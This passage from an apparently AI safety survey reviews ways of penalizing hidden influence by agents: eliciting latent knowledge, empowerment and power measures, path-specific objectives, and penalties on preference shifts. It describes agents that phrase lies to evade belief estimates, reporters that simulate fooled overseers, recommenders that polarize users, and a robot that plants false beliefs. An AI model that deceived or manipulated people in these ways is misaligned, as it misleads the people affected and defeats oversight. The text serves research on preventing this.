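However, the character's belief was much less stable than the reader's knowledge, and it shifted with changes in wording that shouldn't have mattered. A penalty based on such an estimate would register changes in belief that hadn't happened, and an agent might learn to phrase its lies in ways that don't change the estimate.

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered the activations of Gemma-3-4B, another small model, and tested it on 1,000 scenarios about characters' beliefs. Its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. The improvement came with more activity related to emotions and less activity related to analytical thinking. It's hard to tell from this whether steering helped the model represent the characters' beliefs more accurately.

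Decoding can also attribute to the network an inference that the decoder made. *CoSToM* (2026) feeds a model's activations into a second copy of the same model, which then answers questions about a character's beliefs, desires and intentions. Because the second copy is a whole language model, it might infer these from other information in the activations. Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about trained probes in general, since it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both.

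Today's best models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments. The survey reports that they match people on many tests of this kind, though small changes in a test's format can still cause them to make mistakes. An agent that has just sent a lie is also much like someone reading a false-belief story, because the lie is part of its input. So a modern agent probably has some estimate of what the recipient now believes.

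### Getting an honest estimate

Designers still need a way to read that estimate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI has to work out that this will happen to predict the video, but the video doesn't show it.

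The obvious solution is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can check its answers only in easy cases, where at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well: a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI's model contains, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people, which is when the answer matters. If people sometimes mislabel the easy cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

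An impact penalty that relied on a human simulator would miss any effect that the overseers couldn't detect. If they couldn't detect the slander, the reporter would give the same estimate of the coworker's reputation after the message as after waiting. The penalty would then be zero, even if the agent's model contained a good estimate of the damage.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways to fool the existing ones. Friedl and colleagues (2026) restate the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, graphs of what affects an agent's decisions and rewards. Designers could also use probes, which read the network's activations rather than its answers, but they would still need correct labels to train the probes.

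Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable agent's world model from how it pursues different goals rather than from its answers to questions. Designers would have to give the agent goals about a coworker's reputation to recover what it knows about that reputation, so they would first have to specify what a reputation is.

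## Penalties based on other agents' prospects, and designs that remove the incentive

An attainable-utility penalty can miss slander that keeps a coworker from being promoted, because the formula doesn't include her prospects. Designers could add them, so that the agent's reward depends on what other people can still achieve. They could also train the agent so that it gains nothing by influencing people in certain ways, which leaves less influence to measure.

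### Rewarding an agent for how others fare

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, introduced the reward that Klassen and colleagues later extended for the kitchen robot. When the agent finishes its task and leaves the environment to others, it receives an extra term for how well they can expect to do. In the original version, this depends only on the state s′ that the agent leaves behind:

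γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible *value function*, which gives the total reward somebody can expect from s′ onwards. P(V) is the probability of that value function. The different Vs can stand for different people or for different things one person might want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weight α₂ the *caring coefficient*.

The experiments testing this idea used a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Two agents each had to make a box, which took wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. In one experiment the agents acted at the same time, so the first agent received α₂ times the second agent's expected reward at every step. The second agent followed a fixed policy.

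| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. Raising the weight above 1 only moves 8 points from one agent to the other. When the agents acted one after the other, a high weight made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory, although fetching them would have lost the second agent no more points than it lost the first.

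A high weight on one person can also harm someone else. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through the garden. With a weight of 1 on the gardener, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

The extra term is added only at the end, so an agent that expects others to do badly may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can finish from every state.

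With this reward, the agent leaves the sushi on the conveyor belt, as long as it knows that the human wants to eat it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward an agent for its own ability to complete later tasks. To keep it from taking the food, they give credit only for tasks that it could also have completed had it followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

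### Counting the goals and plans that others lose

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply a similar idea to planning programs. Besides minimizing the number of fluents that change, a planner can minimize the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach, either at all or by following particular policies. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that each version can be correctly translated into a planning problem with action costs, which existing planners can solve.

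Whether a penalty counts lost goals or lost policies matters for hidden influence. Suppose a robot moves a spare key from under the doormat to under a flowerpot. The owner could still get into the house by searching, so no goal is lost. But the owner's policy of looking under the doormat and giving up if the key is missing now fails, so one policy is lost. Counting policies can therefore register the effect of a false belief without representing the belief, but only if designers have listed a policy that depends on it.

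### Empowerment

Other researchers try to avoid modelling what people want. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control a person's actions give them over later states. It is the *channel capacity* between the two:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the person's action and S′ is a later state. I is the *mutual information* between them, the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions p(a) the person could use to choose actions. Someone with four buttons that reliably open four different doors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If every button opens the same door, or each opens a door at random, the person has none.

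In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train assistants to maximize *effective empowerment*, the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. The assistant therefore doesn't have to search over everything the person might do. The method outperformed earlier ones on a gridworld with obstacles and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

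Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead. They assume that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that every state can still be reached, which rules out permanent damage. In their model, the person and the assistant also have the same view of the state, so the assistant cannot mislead the person about it.

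Helping one person can reduce another's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) studied this in 5-by-5 gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

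| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander because it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant already assumed a randomly moving bystander when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

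Some of these cases would not count as side effects if the assistant's behavior were compared with doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

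### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C_g²

C_g is the probability that the person attains goal g if they pursue it. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can attain each outcome with probability ½ and has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring C_g therefore gives a higher power score to someone who can attain their goals reliably.

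In a small gridworld, a robot using this measure learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the human's way. It did this in all five training runs without knowing which square the human wanted to reach.

When there are several people, the robot tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−power) over all of them. This protects a person's last choice, though not completely. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is 1.5. Leaving one person with a single option raises their term from 0.5 to 1, and giving more options to only one of the others cannot offset that. But if both of the others end up with more than four options, the sum falls below 1.5 and the robot prefers the result.

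In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a newer version from axioms and work out how a robot using it would behave. A robot that maximizes channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, but theirs would offer about e^β − 1, where a higher β means that people make fewer mistakes. With β = 2, that is about six options. Offering people fewer options can leave them better off, as with the assistant that hid products from an error-prone shopper.

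### How these measures treat hidden influence

Suppose a visitor gets into a driverless taxi with two buttons, one for the museum and one for the park. The visitor is equally likely to want either, and reaching the one they want is worth 1. An assistant can interfere in several ways, and the visitor chooses the park after hearing any of its messages. The first three numeric columns are in bits and count only the two destinations. The last column gives the visitor's expected return, judged by what they want when they choose.

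| What the assistant does | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes both buttons lead to the park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Falsely says the museum is closed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Truthfully says the museum is crowded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuades the visitor to prefer parks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Channel capacity does not change when the visitor hears the lie, because the museum button still works. Effective empowerment falls, but it falls just as far when the visitor hears a helpful truth. Power and expected return are better measures here because both distinguish the lie from the truth, but they work only if the robot's model of the visitor includes the effect of the message.

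None of the four measures distinguishes persuasion from the truthful warning. Power measures what the visitor could attain if they wanted it, and a visitor who wanted to go to the museum still could. Expected return does not fall, because the visitor gets what they now want. Designers could use the visitor's original preferences instead, but the agent would then lose reward whenever somebody changed their mind for a good reason.

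A false belief can even increase these measures. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each limits their pumping only if they think the other checks the water level. Neither checks it, but a robot that falsely tells each farmer that the other checks every day can keep the well from running dry, which preserves options for both. Heitzig and Potham warned in their 2025 paper that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other for reasons like this, and they still list the problem in their 2026 version. They suggest penalizing any gap between what people expect of each other and what the robot's own model predicts.

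These penalties can register the slander because they count the coworker's prospects even if those never affect the agent. But the agent needs a model of her, and an agent that only exchanges emails with her colleague may know almost nothing about her. *Be Considerate* doesn't address how to obtain realistic value functions. Heitzig and Potham's method doesn't require knowing people's actual goals, but it does require a model of how people would pursue each possible goal. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to wishful thinking. For example, a robot might believe it has given people options that they don't understand well enough to use.

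### Removing the reason to manipulate

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to influence *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one of their examples, because it would be difficult, and perhaps unethical, to specify which ones a recommender system should encourage.

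An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this with a thought experiment in which the agent can choose its influence on the variable separately from its other effects. The agent has the incentive if that choice would matter to it. In a diagram of causes and effects, the incentive requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to the agent's reward.

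For a recommender system, a simple diagram looks like this:

```
recommendation ───────────────> clicks ────> reward
      │                           ↑
      └────✕────> opinions ───────┘
```

A recommendation can earn clicks by suiting the user's current opinions, or by changing them so that later recommendations get more clicks. The designers want to keep the first path and cut the second at the link from recommendations to opinions. If clicks could also change opinions, they would have to cut that link too.

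They can't cut the arrow in the real world, so they cut it in the calculation of the reward. First they estimate how the user's opinions would develop under a default action. Then they simulate the effects of the actual recommendation on everything else, with the opinions held at those default values. The agent is trained on the reward from this simulation:

U(a, Z_ā)

Here a is the actual action, and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would be under the default action ā.

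In the earlier example of a simulated recommender that polarized its users, showing a left-leaning user eight right-wing articles and then 15 left-wing ones earned about 12 clicks, compared with about 9 for left-wing articles throughout. With opinions held fixed, the user's chance of clicking stays at 0.1 for right-wing articles and 0.4 for left-wing ones. The manipulative plan then earns only 8 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.4 = 6.8 clicks, so the system does better by leaving the user's opinions alone.

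A path-specific agent can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short way and has no reason to help the person out of the water.

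Designers can estimate the default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or assuming that the state doesn't change. For effects that last more than one step, experiments alone generally can't identify the path-specific reward, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

The agent doesn't have to observe the delicate state, as long as the designers know enough about it to calculate the reward. This is an advantage over a penalty computed from the agent's sensors. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard for anyone to observe.

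### Effects without an incentive

An agent with no reason to influence people may still influence them as a side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes instrumental control incentives from *impact incentives*, which also cover these side effects. Path-specific objectives remove only instrumental control incentives, so they make an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

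Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

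Path-specific objectives help with hidden influence that increases the agent's reward, such as changing opinions to get more clicks. They do nothing about a chatbot that accidentally slanders someone or gives a user the wrong registration deadline, because the chatbot earns no reward from the resulting false beliefs, so there is no path to cut. This limits how well they can make up for the gaps in observation-based penalties. If the task reward depends only on the agent's observations, the agent has no incentive to cause a hidden effect that never influences them.

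### Penalizing changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalize the changes themselves, whether or not the system has a reason to cause them. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. It learns to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The researchers then train the recommender to maximize the expected total of

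r(u_now) + ν₁ · r(u_start) + ν₂ · r(u_natural)

Each r is the value of the chosen item under a different set of preferences. The first uses the user's current preferences, and the second uses their initial ones. The third uses the preferences they would have after seeing random recommendations, as a rough approximation of how preferences change without a recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third values count.

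Suppose a user values cooking videos at 1 and celebrity gossip at 0, and random recommendations wouldn't change that. A recommender could get the user to value gossip at 2. On current preferences alone, a gossip video would then score 2 and a cooking video 1. With both weights set to 1, a gossip video scores 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and a cooking video scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. So this reward can register successful persuasion, which the measures in the taxi example couldn't distinguish from a truthful warning.

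Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table shows average totals over a session, with equal weights.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

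The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The higher sum is unsurprising, since the recommender trained on it. More encouragingly, a penalized recommender trained only on the learned user model still scored 15.52 on the users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one trained the same way.

However, the learned model estimated that unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm. Carroll and colleagues also had to assume how users choose between items given their preferences, and real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it can also count against a recommender that introduces someone to a hobby they would never have found at random.

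Both methods protect only what designers include in their models, a limitation shared by goals defined on an inferred world state. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, recommendations also changed users' loyalty to the service. The researchers did not treat loyalty as delicate because they considered it acceptable to earn it through good recommendations, and loyalty changed about as fast with their method as without it. If designers protected users' political opinions but left their sleep out of the diagram, the system could still learn to get more clicks by keeping people up at night.
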